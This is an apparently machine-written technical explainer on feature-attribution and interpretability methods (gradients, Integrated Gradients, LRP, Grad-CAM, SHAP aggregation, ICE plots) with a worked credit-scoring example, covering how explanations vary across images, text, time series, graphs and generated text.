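Unlike a decision tree's output, a neural network's output changes smoothly enough to differentiate. The gradient for a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The procedure used in training to compute gradients backwards through the layers can also compute the gradients for all the input features in a single pass, however many there are.

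For the credit score f = 2·x1 + 3·x1·x2², the gradients are:

- income: 2 + 3·x2², which is 5 at (1, 1, 1)
- years in the job: 6·x1·x2, which is 6
- neighbourhood wealth: 0

**Gradient times input** multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. All the values are 1 here, so the result is again (5, 6, 0). This is a poor way to divide up the score, because it puts years ahead of income and the numbers sum to 11 instead of 5. An applicant could still use it to see which small improvement would help most, since the square is steep near 1 and small changes in years matter a lot.

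Gradients can also be zero for features that affect the prediction. Suppose the bank caps the score at 4. Our applicant's uncapped score is 5, so a small change in any feature leaves the capped score at 4, and all three gradients are 0. Sarpong and Commey call this saturation, where a feature can change the prediction a great deal but still have a gradient near zero because the function is flat at that point.

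In images, raw gradients also look noisy. **SmoothGrad** adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients. In the credit example, if the noise has standard deviation σ in each feature, the average gradient for income is 5 + 3σ², while the average for years stays at 6. Years still ranks first at σ = 0.2, but income overtakes it at σ = 0.6, by 6.08 to 6. The choice of σ can therefore change the ranking, as the choice of width can in LIME.

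The average gradient that SmoothGrad computes describes a blurred version of the model. Some versions of SmoothGrad average the sizes of the gradients without their signs, so the result no longer describes even the blurred model. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, a benchmark of 17 methods, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) found that smoothing made maps more concentrated but did not substantially improve their faithfulness scores.

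### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced Integrated Gradients in 2017. The method starts from a baseline input, moves in a straight line to the actual input, and averages the gradients along the way. For input x and baseline x′, the attribution of feature i is

IG(i) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i at the point x′ + α·(x − x′) dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the credit example with a baseline of zero, the point on the line is (α, α, α), so:

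- income: ∫₀¹ (2 + 3α²) dα = 2 + 1 = 3
- years in the job: ∫₀¹ 6α² dα = 2
- neighbourhood wealth: 0

These add up to the score of 5. Integrated Gradients always has this property, called completeness:

Σ IG(i) = f(x) − f(x′)

By the chain rule, each small step along the line changes the output by the sum of each feature's gradient times that feature's change. Integrated Gradients adds up each feature's share of these changes, so its attributions sum to the total change in output from the baseline to the input. The method also works on the capped model, because most of the line lies below a score of 4, where the gradients are not zero. The attributions for that model are about 2.54 for income and 1.46 for years.

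Methods that satisfy completeness can still divide the same total differently. Shapley values satisfy it too, and they gave (3.5, 1.5). Both methods use the same baseline, so the difference comes from the route they take from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value averages over the routes that raise one feature at a time, while Integrated Gradients raises all features together, along the diagonal. There, the square in 3·x1·x2² makes the term respond twice as strongly to years as to income, so years get 2 of the 3 shared points.

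Several sets of axioms single out the diagonal as the right route, but, as Sarpong and Commey point out, each set restricts in advance what kind of method to consider. The strongest argument for the diagonal may be that its attributions, unlike those of path-dependent TreeSHAP, depend only on the function the model computes, so two networks that always give the same outputs get the same attributions.

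In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum, typically of 20 to 300 gradients, and completeness provides a check on the error. With ten evenly spaced points ending at the applicant, the attributions sum to about 5.47, and with 100 points they sum to about 5.05. Using a single point at the applicant's own values is the same as gradient times input, which gives a total of 11.

The baseline matters here as well. With a baseline of 0.5 for every feature, income gets 1.875 and years gets 1.75. With a black baseline for an image, black pixels always get zero, even if the model relies on them, because x_i − x′_i is zero. A variant called Expected Gradients averages over many baselines taken from the data.

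Gradients do not solve the problem of inputs that never occur either. For f*, the other model that fits the bank's records, which has the extra term 10·(x3 − x1), Integrated Gradients gives (−7, 2, 10). Income equals neighbourhood wealth at every point on the line from zero to the applicant, so all of these inputs look like real applicants. But the gradient at each point measures what happens when income changes and neighbourhood wealth does not. The numbers still sum to 5, so a developer who checked only completeness would not notice the problem.

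### Passing the score back through the layers

**DeepLIFT** gets a complete attribution without computing gradients at many points. It runs the network on the input and on the baseline, then measures how much each neuron's value changes between the two. In the capped example, the cap's input rises from 0 to 5 and its output rises from 0 to 4. The gradient there is 0, but the ratio of the two changes is 4/5, and DeepLIFT passes that ratio back to the previous layer. In a network made only of weighted sums and simple one-input functions, the resulting attributions are close to those of Integrated Gradients when the changes are small. With other components, the two methods can give different attributions.

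**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) starts with the output score and hands it back layer by layer, so that each layer receives the same total. The basic rule is

R(i) = Σ_j [ x_i·w_ij / Σ_k x_k·w_kj ] · R(j)

where R(j) is the relevance of neuron j, x_i is the value of neuron i in the layer before, and w_ij is the weight between them. Each neuron's relevance goes back to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. For example, if a neuron has a relevance of 5 and received contributions of 3 and 1, the inputs get 3.75 and 1.25.

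When contributions nearly cancel, the relevance scores can become very large. If the contributions are 3 and −2.9, the denominator is 0.1, and the inputs get 150 and −145. These scores still sum to 5, but they would not give an applicant a useful explanation. A common remedy, the ε-rule, adds a small constant to the denominator, which loses a little of the total. Other rules favour positive contributions, and users often apply different rules to different layers. LRP is therefore a family of methods, and writing only "we used LRP" leaves out much of the detail. Under some of these rules, even a feature that the model ignores can receive relevance.

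### Looking at the middle of the network

Some methods use the internals to show something that queries cannot reach, namely what happens in the layers between input and output.

**Grad-CAM** does this for convolutional networks, the kind that long dominated image recognition. Such a network turns a picture into a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each of which responds to some pattern. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each map in a late layer, averages it over the positions to get one weight per map, and combines the maps:

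heat at a position = max(0, Σ_k weight(k) · map k at that position)

If two maps have weights 0.5 and −0.2, a position where their values are 4 and 3 gets 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. A position where their values are 1 and 5 gets 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which the program sets to 0. The program then stretches the result to the size of the picture. In ResNet-50, a common image network, the last grid is 7 by 7 for a picture 224 pixels wide, so each cell covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels. At that resolution, Grad-CAM can show that the network used the dog and not the sofa, but it can hardly show which part of the ear the network used. The values in the heatmap also don't add up to the score. A later variant, HiResCAM, drops the averaging because a map built from averaged weights may not match what the network used.

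**Attention maps** plot the attention weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models and many image models. A transformer divides its input into tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image. In each layer, attention weights determine how much information each token receives from the others. The network computes these weights anyway, so plotting them takes almost no extra computation.

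Attention weights may not explain the output, because a weight shows how much of a token gets mixed in, but not what later layers do with it or whether it counts for or against the predicted class. Sarpong and Commey summarise studies in which quite different attention weights led to nearly the same prediction. In reply to such findings, Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention can still be one plausible explanation without being the only one, and proposed tests for that. This is a weaker claim than most people probably have in mind when they look at a highlighted sentence.

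*Attention rollout* combines attention across layers. It averages each layer's attention weights with the identity matrix, which represents each token's own content passing forward, and multiplies the resulting matrices together. If 60% of each token's attention weight is on itself and 40% is on the only other token, the averaged shares are 80% and 20%. After two such layers, they are 68% and 32%.

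**Concept activation vectors** are the basis of TCAV, the method for concepts chosen by the user, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. To find out whether stripes matter for "zebra", a developer goes through these steps:

1. Collect pictures with stripes and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both through the network and record the values in one chosen layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. The direction from "random" to "stripes" is the concept activation vector.
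4. For each zebra picture, compute whether the zebra score rises when the layer's values move a little in that direction.
5. Report the share of zebra pictures for which it rises.

If the vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient of the zebra score is (2, −1), the rate of change is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. If the rate is positive, as it is here, for 80 out of 100 pictures, the TCAV score is 0.8. A classifier can find some direction between almost any two groups of pictures, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with different random sets and test whether the scores differ from chance. The score also depends on the layer and the example pictures, and the method covers only concepts that someone thought to test.

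### A check with random weights

Many of these methods produce convincing pictures, so it is hard to tell by eye whether a picture has anything to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two simple tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working backwards, and compared the maps before and after. This erases what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels.

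Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, but guided backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation produces crisp outlines by discarding negative signals as it moves back through the layers. Randomizing the model's weights barely changed its maps, which looked rather like the output of a program that finds edges in a picture.

The study also pointed to a weakness in methods that multiply by the input. If an image shows a white digit on a black background and black is coded as zero, gradient times input gives every background pixel a score of zero whatever the network's weights are. The outline of the digit can therefore appear in the explanation even if the network is untrained.

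In *When Explanations Lie* (2020), Sixt, Granz and Landgraf extended this criticism to methods that change the rules of the backward pass. All the methods they studied except DeepLIFT, including versions of LRP, produced maps that hardly depended on the later layers, and they gave a mathematical reason. However, Sarpong and Commey list LRP as passing the randomisation check and Grad-CAM as passing only in part. Whether LRP passes seems to depend on which rules the user picks.

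Yona and Greenfeld, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), argued that some failures come from the tasks in the original experiments. If the object is the only thing in the picture, maps from two quite different models may both highlight it. Binder and colleagues (2023) showed that uninformative maps can score well on the check. They also found that strongly active parts of a network tend to keep their influence after the layers above them are randomized, so even a good map should change only partly.

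The check can therefore raise suspicion about a method, but it is poor for ranking methods because passing it proves little: noise passes too. A map that doesn't depend on the model's weights can't reveal much about what the model learned. The case against guided backpropagation remains strong because theory supports it.

### What access buys and what it costs

Methods that read a model's internals often use less computation to get an answer that queries could also provide. Interventional TreeSHAP computes the same values that KernelSHAP estimates from samples. Han and colleagues cite a proof that SmoothGrad converges to the same explanation as C-LIME, a version of LIME that adds continuous noise and needs only the model's outputs. The difference in computation can be very large. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Estimating the gradient for every value by changing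 one at a time would take that many extra queries, whereas reading the internals takes one backward pass through the network.

A method that reads a model's internals may stop working when the architecture changes, as happened when many image researchers moved from convolutional networks to transformers. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients still worked because they need only a differentiable function. Grad-CAM uses grids of feature maps, but a transformer has a list of tokens, so anyone applying Grad-CAM to one has to choose a layer and arrange its tokens back into a grid.

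The standard rules of LRP and DeepLIFT divide up sums and don't determine how to split a product. This is a problem for transformers because attention multiplies signals that all come from the input, much as the credit formula multiplies income by years. Klein and colleagues report that LRP no longer preserves the total on transformers and works there only with one restricted rule. Chefer and colleagues had to build a new version that passes relevance back through the attention layers.

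To measure how much the architecture mattered, Klein and colleagues tested each method on two convolutional networks and one transformer for each of three kinds of visual data. The rankings of most methods changed little between architectures, but those of LRP and the Grad-CAM family changed more. For transformers, they recommend the attention-based version of LRP over the ordinary one. This advice is less certain than the finding that LRP's ranking depends on the architecture, because their metrics disagreed strongly about attention methods.

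None of this helps if the bank buys its scores from a vendor and sees only the outputs. The developer could still estimate the gradients with four queries by nudging each of three features, but if the vendor uses trees, the estimates will usually be zero. Another option, which Wettenstein and colleagues find in recent work, is to train a tree ensemble to imitate the vendor's model and run TreeSHAP on this copy. The computation is then fast and exact again, but it explains the copy rather than the vendor's model. In the bank's data, a copy that used neighbourhood wealth in place of income would match every past score but give the applicant the wrong reason.

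## What does an explanation of one decision say about the whole model?

Whether an explanation should be local or global depends on who it is for. In *Managing explanations*, a paper for financial supervisors, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) note that local explanations matter more to individual customers, and global ones to developers, validators and regulators. A regulator might ask, for example, whether the bank's model relies on neighbourhood wealth for anybody.

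People often explain a whole model by collecting local explanations. Jung and Bracke (2019), writing on the Bank of England's staff blog, describe a complex model that predicts defaults from data on 6 million UK mortgages. To show a manager how it works in general, they averaged the drivers of thousands of individual predictions. These averages were very similar for the complex model and a simple one, with a few exceptions such as the interest rate. Yet *Machine learning explainability in finance*, the research paper behind the post, reports that explanations vary significantly between groups of loans. Both findings can be true because two models can have the same average drivers and still differ on individual borrowers.

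Averaging local explanations doesn't always save computation either. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) compares how hard local and global explanations are to compute, and finds that local ones are harder in some cases and global ones in others.

### How an average can hide an effect

Take the model g = x1·x2, where x2 is +1 for half the people and −1 for the other half. Raising x1 by one changes every person's output, by +1 or by −1. Partial dependence gives everyone the same x1 and averages the outputs:

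PD(x1) = ½·x1·(+1) + ½·x1·(−1) = 0

The curve is flat, exactly as it would be for a feature the model ignores.

The same thing happens with trained models. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) simulated 1,000 observations in which the outcome rises by 5 per unit of one feature when a second feature is positive, and falls by 5 per unit when the second is negative. They fitted boosted trees to the data, and in the partial dependence plot, the first feature seemed hardly to matter.

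Their remedy is the individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot, which has a separate curve for each person:

ICE(x) for person i = f(x, other features of person i)

The partial dependence curve is the average of these curves. For g, an ICE plot shows two groups of lines, one rising and one falling. If all the curves are parallel, the feature does not interact with any other feature in the model.

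Goldstein and colleagues also tried the plots on a random forest that predicted Boston house prices. The partial dependence curve for the age of the homes was nearly flat. But when they shifted the individual curves to start from the same point, the curves spread out in both directions, by up to about 14% of the range of prices. Colouring the curves by number of rooms suggested why, since the predicted price rose with age in areas with larger homes and fell elsewhere.

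ICE plots get crowded quickly, so people often draw only a sample of the curves. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021) points out that ICE plots also don't solve the problem of correlated features. The income curve for someone in the richest neighbourhood still includes a prediction for that person with no income.

### Adding up SHAP values

The usual way to turn local attributions into a global ranking is to average their sizes without their signs:

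importance(j) = (1/m) · Σ |SHAP value of feature j for applicant i|

where m is the number of applicants. Here are the SHAP values for the credit score, with the bank's four equally common kinds of past applicant supplying the values of absent features:

| Income, years | Score | SHAP, income | SHAP, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 5 | 2.125 | 1.125 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1.375 | −1.125 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | −2.125 | 0.375 |
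| 0, 0 | 0 | −1.375 | −0.375 |
| Mean absolute value | | 1.75 | 0.75 |

If the signs were kept, both columns would average zero. Dropping the signs also solves the problem in the example of g. If x1, like x2, is +1 or −1 equally often, and the two are independent, the SHAP value of x1 is always +½ or −½, so its importance is ½ instead of zero.

However, the ranking no longer shows whether a feature raises or lowers the output. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) prove in *φ-Table* that the most important feature can have no overall upward or downward effect. Their example is a model that responds to the square of a feature, so high and low values both raise the output.

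The average also doesn't separate how large an effect is from how common it is. A feature that changes the prediction for one applicant in a hundred by 10 points has an importance of 0.1, the same as a feature that changes everybody's by 0.1. Lundberg and colleagues therefore prefer a plot with one dot per person. In their model of death risk, based on 14,407 people, such plots showed that some features with low average importance were extremely important for a few individuals.

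A more serious problem, for the regulator at least, is that an importance of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, constructed a function that clearly depends on a feature whose SHAP value is zero at every point in the data. A smaller example along the same lines is

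h = 6·x1 + x3 − 2·x1·x3

Suppose income (x1) and neighbourhood wealth (x3) are both 0 for half the past applicants and both 1 for the rest. A rich neighbourhood adds 1 point for someone without income and subtracts 1 point for someone with income. These two effects cancel in the Shapley formula, so neighbourhood wealth gets a SHAP value of 0 for every past applicant.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values. In the example, this creates applicants with income in poor neighbourhoods and applicants without income in wealthy ones, and the importance of neighbourhood wealth becomes 0.25. For models with d features and outputs between 0 and 1, they also prove that if a feature's importance on the shuffled data is at most ε, some function that ignores the feature approximates the model with a mean squared error below d²·ε.

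That guarantee is weak for models with many features. With 30 features the bound is 900·ε, but always predicting 0.5 gives an error of at most 0.25. So the guarantee adds nothing unless ε is below about 0.0003.

Collections of local values can still be good at finding faults. Lundberg and colleagues took a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take and computed SHAP values for its errors instead of its predictions. They deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The overall error did not reveal the swap, but the plot of SHAP values for one of the rooms showed when it began. A similar plot exposed a temporary fault in the hospital's records that nobody had known about.

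### Local values that aren't purely local

A SHAP value for one applicant can also depend on how the model treats other people. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) shows this for models that use different formulas in different regions of the data, even when the features are independent and the values are computed exactly.

Suppose a bank's score is 4 times income for existing customers and 4 times neighbourhood wealth for new ones. Half the applicants are new, and average neighbourhood wealth is 0.5. An existing customer in the richest neighbourhood gets a SHAP value of 0.5 for neighbourhood wealth, although the model never uses that feature for existing customers. This happens because SHAP averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features can be added. In half of those orders, neighbourhood wealth is added before customer status, while the method is still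 averaging over both formulas.

This is the correct Shapley value for the comparison SHAP makes. But if the bank gave neighbourhood wealth as a reason for this customer's score, the customer would misunderstand how the bank reached it.

### Surrogates for the whole model

A global surrogate is a simple model fitted to the complex model's outputs across a dataset. The developer can measure how well it imitates the original:

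fidelity = 1 − Σ(model output − surrogate output)² / Σ(model output − average model output)²

For the bank's four kinds of applicant, the best linear surrogate is −0.75 + 3.5·income + 1.5·years, with a fidelity of 0.87. A decision tree with three leaves would reproduce all four scores exactly. But either surrogate could use neighbourhood wealth in place of income and fit equally well, so high fidelity isn't enough to answer the regulator's question.

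The methods give quite different results for x1 in the model g:

| Method | Result for x1 |
|---|---|
| Partial dependence | flat line |
| ICE curves | half rise, half fall |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | ½ |
| Linear surrogate | coefficient 0, fidelity 0 |

Like partial dependence, the surrogate misses the effect, but the developer can tell from its fidelity of 0 not to trust it. Kim and colleagues build on this by fitting a linear surrogate to the features with the highest SHAP importance and reporting its fidelity next to the coefficients.

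Zhou and Hu (2023) note in *Evolutionary Approaches to Explainable Machine Learning* that a surrogate for a sufficiently complex model will either imitate it poorly or become too big to interpret.

### What can a local explanation rule out?

Can someone who receives a local explanation conclude anything about how the model treats other people? Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, turn this into a mathematical question for tabular data. Their test has four steps:

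1. Start with every function the model could be, given what the recipient already knows about it.
2. Keep the functions that make the same prediction for this applicant.
3. Among those, keep the ones that would also get the same explanation.
4. Draw a random sample of other people, and compare the patterns of predictions that the functions from steps 2 and 3 can produce on it.

The explanation is *informative* if there is a nonzero probability that the functions left after step 3 can produce fewer patterns. This requirement is weak, since ruling out a single pattern is enough.

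Gradients fail the test if the model could be any differentiable function, because we then can't use the gradient at one point to infer anything about the model's predictions elsewhere. For example, subtracting 0.01·sin(1000·(x1 − 1)) from the credit score changes each person's score by at most 0.01, but it changes our applicant's gradient for income from 5 to −5.

Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other methods:

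| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even one with a limit on the size of its gradient | there is also a limit on how fast the gradient changes |
| SHAP | a tree of any depth | the tree has a known maximum depth |
| Anchor | a tree of any depth, and the precision is below 100% | the precision is 100%, or the tree has a known maximum depth |
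| Any counterfactual | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree has a known maximum depth |
| Nearest counterfactual | none of the classes above | always, for those classes |

The nearest counterfactual does better because nobody closer to the applicant gets the other decision. In the credit example, the nearest refusal by straight-line distance is about 0.14 away, so the bank approves everyone closer than that. However, most programs can't guarantee that they have found the nearest counterfactual.

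Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them. A sufficiently flexible function can match each explanation by changing only in tiny areas that a random sample will miss. Correlated data can make SHAP uninformative even about simple functions. If two features are always equal, as income and neighbourhood wealth are at the bank, this can happen with functions that are constant on each cell of a coarse grid.

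These proofs are about certainty. A developer may reasonably think that training is unlikely to produce a wiggle of exactly the wrong shape, and may treat an explanation as evidence without ruling out every alternative. Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic version to future research. They accept that explanations can be useful heuristics for debugging, but object to relying on them in high-risk settings.

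### Do real models meet the conditions?

Every trained tree has a finite depth, so tree models technically meet the condition. But the theorem is about single trees, and Lundberg and colleagues' model of death risk has 6,765 trees of depth at most 4. Stacking them into one tree could give a depth of 27,060. The proof for trees of depth K relies on a sample of more than 2^K points, which means at least 17 points for one tree of depth 4 and a number with more than 8,000 digits for the merged tree. SHAP values for such a model may be informative in the formal sense without letting anyone conclude much in practice.

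Many neural networks don't meet the condition for gradients. Amoukou and Brunel note that networks with the common ReLU activation consist of linear pieces. The gradient is constant within a piece but can jump at its edge, so there is no limit on how fast it changes. According to Günther and colleagues, a gradient is still informative if it is known to be stable near the applicant. A developer with the network's weights could check that, but the applicant could not.

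Even when there is a limit on how fast the gradient can change, the size of that limit matters. The credit formula is smooth, and its gradient changes by at most about 9.7 per unit of distance. The applicant's income gradient is 5, so a developer can conclude that lowering income by 0.1 would lower the score by 0.45 to 0.55 points. For a change of 1, the same calculation allows an error of nearly 5 points, as large as the score itself.

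A limit on how fast the score changes also makes counterfactuals informative, provided the recipient learns the counterfactual's score. The credit score changes by at most about 7.8 points per unit of distance. The counterfactual with 0.81 years in the job scores 3.97, just under the cut-off of 4, so the limit guarantees a refusal only within about 0.004 of it. Without any explanation, the limit and the applicant's own score of 5 guarantee approval within about 0.13 of the applicant, a much larger distance than the counterfactual's guarantee covers.

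### What a developer can infer

Carrillo and colleagues suggest two things that are each only partly true: that people can build a global understanding from local explanations, and that going from global to local is straightforward.

A local test can prove that a model uses a feature. If changing only neighbourhood wealth changes one applicant's score, the model relies on neighbourhood wealth for at least that applicant. But attributions of zero for a thousand applicants don't prove that the model never uses it, as h shows. To establish that, the developer has to look inside the model, for instance by checking that no tree in an ensemble splits on neighbourhood wealth. Even then, the model may be using income as a proxy for neighbourhood wealth.

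The developer can work out any single decision from a global account of the model only if that account is complete, as with a short rule list. Neighbourhood wealth played no direct part in anyone's refusal if the model doesn't use it. Importance rankings and average curves aren't enough to explain a single decision. A high importance for income doesn't mean that income caused this refusal, and a flat curve for income doesn't mean that more income would leave this applicant's score unchanged. Before telling the applicant that a higher income would help, the developer should rerun the model with the applicant's income raised and their other details unchanged.

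## What changes with the kind of data and the task?

The developer can easily rerun the bank's model with a higher income because income is a named column in a table. The developer can change it without changing the others, and the applicant knows what it means. A photograph has no equivalent of such a column. A single pixel means nothing to a viewer, and no colour represents a missing pixel.

Many of the methods described so far accept any list of numbers, so they will usually produce some explanation for an image or a heart recording. But someone first has to decide what counts as a feature and how to remove one.

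| Data | Possible features | Ways to make one absent | What a person reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | columns | a typical value from past data | a list of numbers, a rule |
| Image | pixels, patches, objects | grey, blur, a plausible filling | a heat map |
| Text | word pieces, words, sentences | deletion, a mask, other words | highlighted words |
| Time series | time steps, stretches, frequencies | zero, the average, a smooth bridge | a marked curve or spectrum |
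| Graph | nodes, edges, node attributes | deletion | a small part of the graph |
| 3D points | points, parts of a shape | deletion, a move to the centre | a coloured shape |

### Images

Changing one pixel rarely changes a classifier's output by much, so methods for images usually work on regions. RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in 2018, covers random parts of a picture thousands of times and records the class score each time. A pixel's importance is roughly the average score over the masks that left it visible:

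importance(pixel) = Σ score(m)·m(pixel) / Σ m(pixel)

where m(pixel) is 1 if mask m shows the pixel and 0 if it hides it. Suppose the score for "dog" averages 0.7 over the masks that show the dog's head and 0.4 over those that show a patch of lawn. The lawn doesn't get zero, because many masks that show the lawn also show the dog. Only the differences within a map mean anything.

In pathology, where tissue scans contain billions of pixels, it is harder to choose how to remove a feature and what to count as one. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* warns that a blacked-out patch doesn't look like any tissue, which distorts the attribution. It also describes using SHAP with cells, glands or regions of tissue as the features. A pathologist can read such an explanation far more easily than a heat map, but its faithfulness depends on how someone defined a cell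 or a gland.

### Text

The tokens that a language model receives are often pieces of words, but readers want explanations in terms of whole words or phrases. If a method's scores are additive, a program can sum the scores of the pieces. It is harder to test what happens when a word is absent. If a developer deletes "not" from "the film was not good", a normal sentence with the opposite meaning remains. Deleting "film" leaves a broken sentence, and the model's output may change only because the sentence is broken.

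Input marginalization, a method that Kim, Yi and colleagues published in 2020, avoids broken sentences. A second language model proposes words for the gap, and the method averages the classifier's output over them:

p(class, word absent) = Σ P(w given the rest) · p(class, sentence with w)

Suppose a classifier rates "the film was good" 95% likely to be positive. The second model replaces "good" with "great" with probability 0.6 and with "dull" with probability 0.4, and the classifier rates those sentences 95% and 5% likely to be positive. The average rating is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59, so "good" raised the output from 0.59 to 0.95. As with realistic replacements in tables, a word that is easy to guess from the rest of the text gets almost no importance, even if the classifier relies on it.

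*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of missing words during training instead. Its model, Steerling-8B, learned to fill in words hidden by a special mask token, so an input with masked words resembles its training data. This works well for anyone training a model from scratch, but it doesn't help with an existing model that was trained without such a token.

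### Time series

Researchers have paid much less attention to sound than to pictures. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found applications to computer vision in 46% of the papers, to text in 26%, and to speech or audio in less than 1%. (The language model's answers agreed with their own in 88% of a small sample.)

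The software for time series in general reflects this. For *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*, Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub and found six frameworks that explicitly support time series, up from one in 2022. The six contain 51 explanation methods, but only 16 come from work on time series. The other 35 may run on time series, but often nobody has checked that they suit such data. Only one of the 51 can explain a prediction in terms of frequencies.

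Frequencies matter because a pitch or a vibration doesn't happen at any single moment. The one method that covers them, DFT-LRP, combines LRP with the Fourier transform, which rewrites a signal as a sum of regular waves. LRP first gives each time step t a relevance R(t). The method then passes that relevance on to the waves, in proportion to what each contributed to the signal's value x(t):

R(wave k) = Σ over t of [ share of x(t) that comes from wave k ] · R(t)

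An explanation of a model's output on a recording can look different depending on whether it assigns relevance to time steps or to waves. For example, the recording (3, 1, 3, 1) is the sum of a constant part, (2, 2, 2, 2), and an alternating part, (1, −1, 1, −1). A model that computes the first value minus the second plus the third minus the fourth outputs 4. The relevance of the time steps is (3, −1, 3, −1), which makes it look as if some moments counted for the output and others against it. When relevance is assigned to waves instead, the constant part gets 2 − 2 + 2 − 2 = 0 and the alternating part gets 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, which shows that the output depends only on the alternation.

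Peter and colleagues show the same effect on real recordings. They trained a network to tell female from male speakers saying the word "nine", and it classified every test recording correctly. For one female and one male recording, DFT-LRP's time-domain explanation was a scatter of marks on the peaks of the sound wave, which few people could interpret. In the frequency domain, the highest relevance fell within the usual range of fundamental frequency for the speaker's sex, about 165 to 255 Hz for women and 90 to 155 Hz for men. Two recordings are too few to establish how reliable the method is, but they show that a correct explanation can be unreadable in the wrong domain.

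Electrocardiograms are different because cardiologists read their patterns directly in time. The difficulty is that the recording has 12 channels. One conduction fault, right bundle branch block, produces characteristic shapes in two channels, V1 and V6. A heat map can mark both places but can't show whether the model needed the combination. DFT-LRP handles only one channel. Temporal Saliency Rescaling handles several by masking each time step, then each channel, and multiplying the two scores. If a step gets 0.5 and a channel gets 0.4, that channel's reading at that step gets 0.2. These scores still leave out any dependence between channels.

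### Graphs and 3D shapes

A graph consists of things and the links between them, such as bank accounts and payments. A model that flags an account as fraudulent may rely on the account's own attributes or on its links. GNNExplainer, which Ying and colleagues introduced in 2019, searches for a small part of the graph that is enough to produce the same prediction. It gives each edge a mask value between 0 and 1 and adjusts the values by gradient descent. In simplified form, it tries to

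minimise −log P(original prediction, with masked edges) + λ · Σ mask values

The first term preserves the prediction, and the second removes edges that aren't needed for it. This leaves an investigator with, say, three suspicious payments to look at out of 400. But if the account has payments from two known fraudsters and either one would be enough for the flag, the penalty favours keeping only one. The explanation can therefore omit an edge that the model responds to. Deleting edges can also create impossible inputs, such as a molecule without one of its bonds.

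Laser scanners produce 3D data as a point cloud, an unordered list of positions on the surface of an object. A developer can't remove a point by setting its coordinates to zero, because (0, 0, 0) is also a position. In a 2019 method, Zheng and colleagues instead move points to the centre of the cloud, where they add almost nothing to the object's outline. The gradient with respect to a point's distance from the centre then estimates the point's importance without any deletion. Moving a point to the middle of a car is a reasonable substitute for removing it, but the classifier may treat a point in the middle of a ring as part of a different object.

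### What exactly is the output?

For a refused loan, the developer explains the probability of "refuse". Other tasks leave more to decide.

In regression, the explanation depends on what the developer compares the output with. If a model values a house at £300,000 and the average house at £250,000, SHAP values divide the £50,000 difference among the features. If the developer instead compares the house with the one next door, valued at £290,000, SHAP values divide only £10,000, and a different feature may get the largest share.

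In ranking, the output is an order, so an explanation of one item's score may not show why it ranks above another. Suppose the bank has money for one loan and ranks applicants by credit score. Our applicant scores 5, and a rival with the same income and half the years in the job scores 2.75. With the all-zero baseline, Shapley values attribute 3.5 of our applicant's 5 points to income, even though the two applicants have the same income. With the rival as the baseline, they attribute 0 to income and the whole 2.25-point difference to years in the job.

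Forecasts have many outputs. A model that predicts the next 24 hours of electricity demand from the past 168 has 168 × 24 = 4,032 input-output pairs to explain, so someone has to choose whether to explain one hour, the daily total or the peak. Peter and colleagues mention PAX-TS, a method for explaining forecasts that can also show dependencies between channels but takes more computation. They consider forecasting and anomaly detection even less studied than time-series classification.

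In anomaly detection, the model scores how unusual an input is. If an explanation method compares the input with a baseline, that baseline has to be a normal input, since a row of zeros may itself be an anomaly. Many detectors compress the input, reconstruct it and use the reconstruction error as the score. Blaming the feature with the largest error can be misleading. Suppose two sensors normally agree but now read 10 and 4, and the detector reconstructs both as 7. Each has a squared error of 9, so each gets half the blame, even if only the second sensor is broken.

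### When the answer is a page long

Attribution is harder for text generation than for any of these tasks. A language model produces one token at a time, and an attribution method can explain the probability of each one. Scoring every token of a 2,000-token prompt for every token of a 500-token answer produces a million scores. Each token also depends on the answer so far. If the model has already written "the bank refused the loan because of low", the word "income" follows largely from those words, and the attribution may highlight them instead of the document in the prompt.

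A developer can explain the whole answer at once by adding up the logarithms of the token probabilities:

log P(answer) = Σ log P(token, given the prompt and the earlier tokens)

But this total covers only one exact wording. Suppose removing a sentence from the prompt lowers the probability of "refused" from 0.8 to 0.1 and raises the probability of "declined" from 0.1 to 0.8. The total falls by about 2.1, which looks like a large effect, although the answer still means the same thing.

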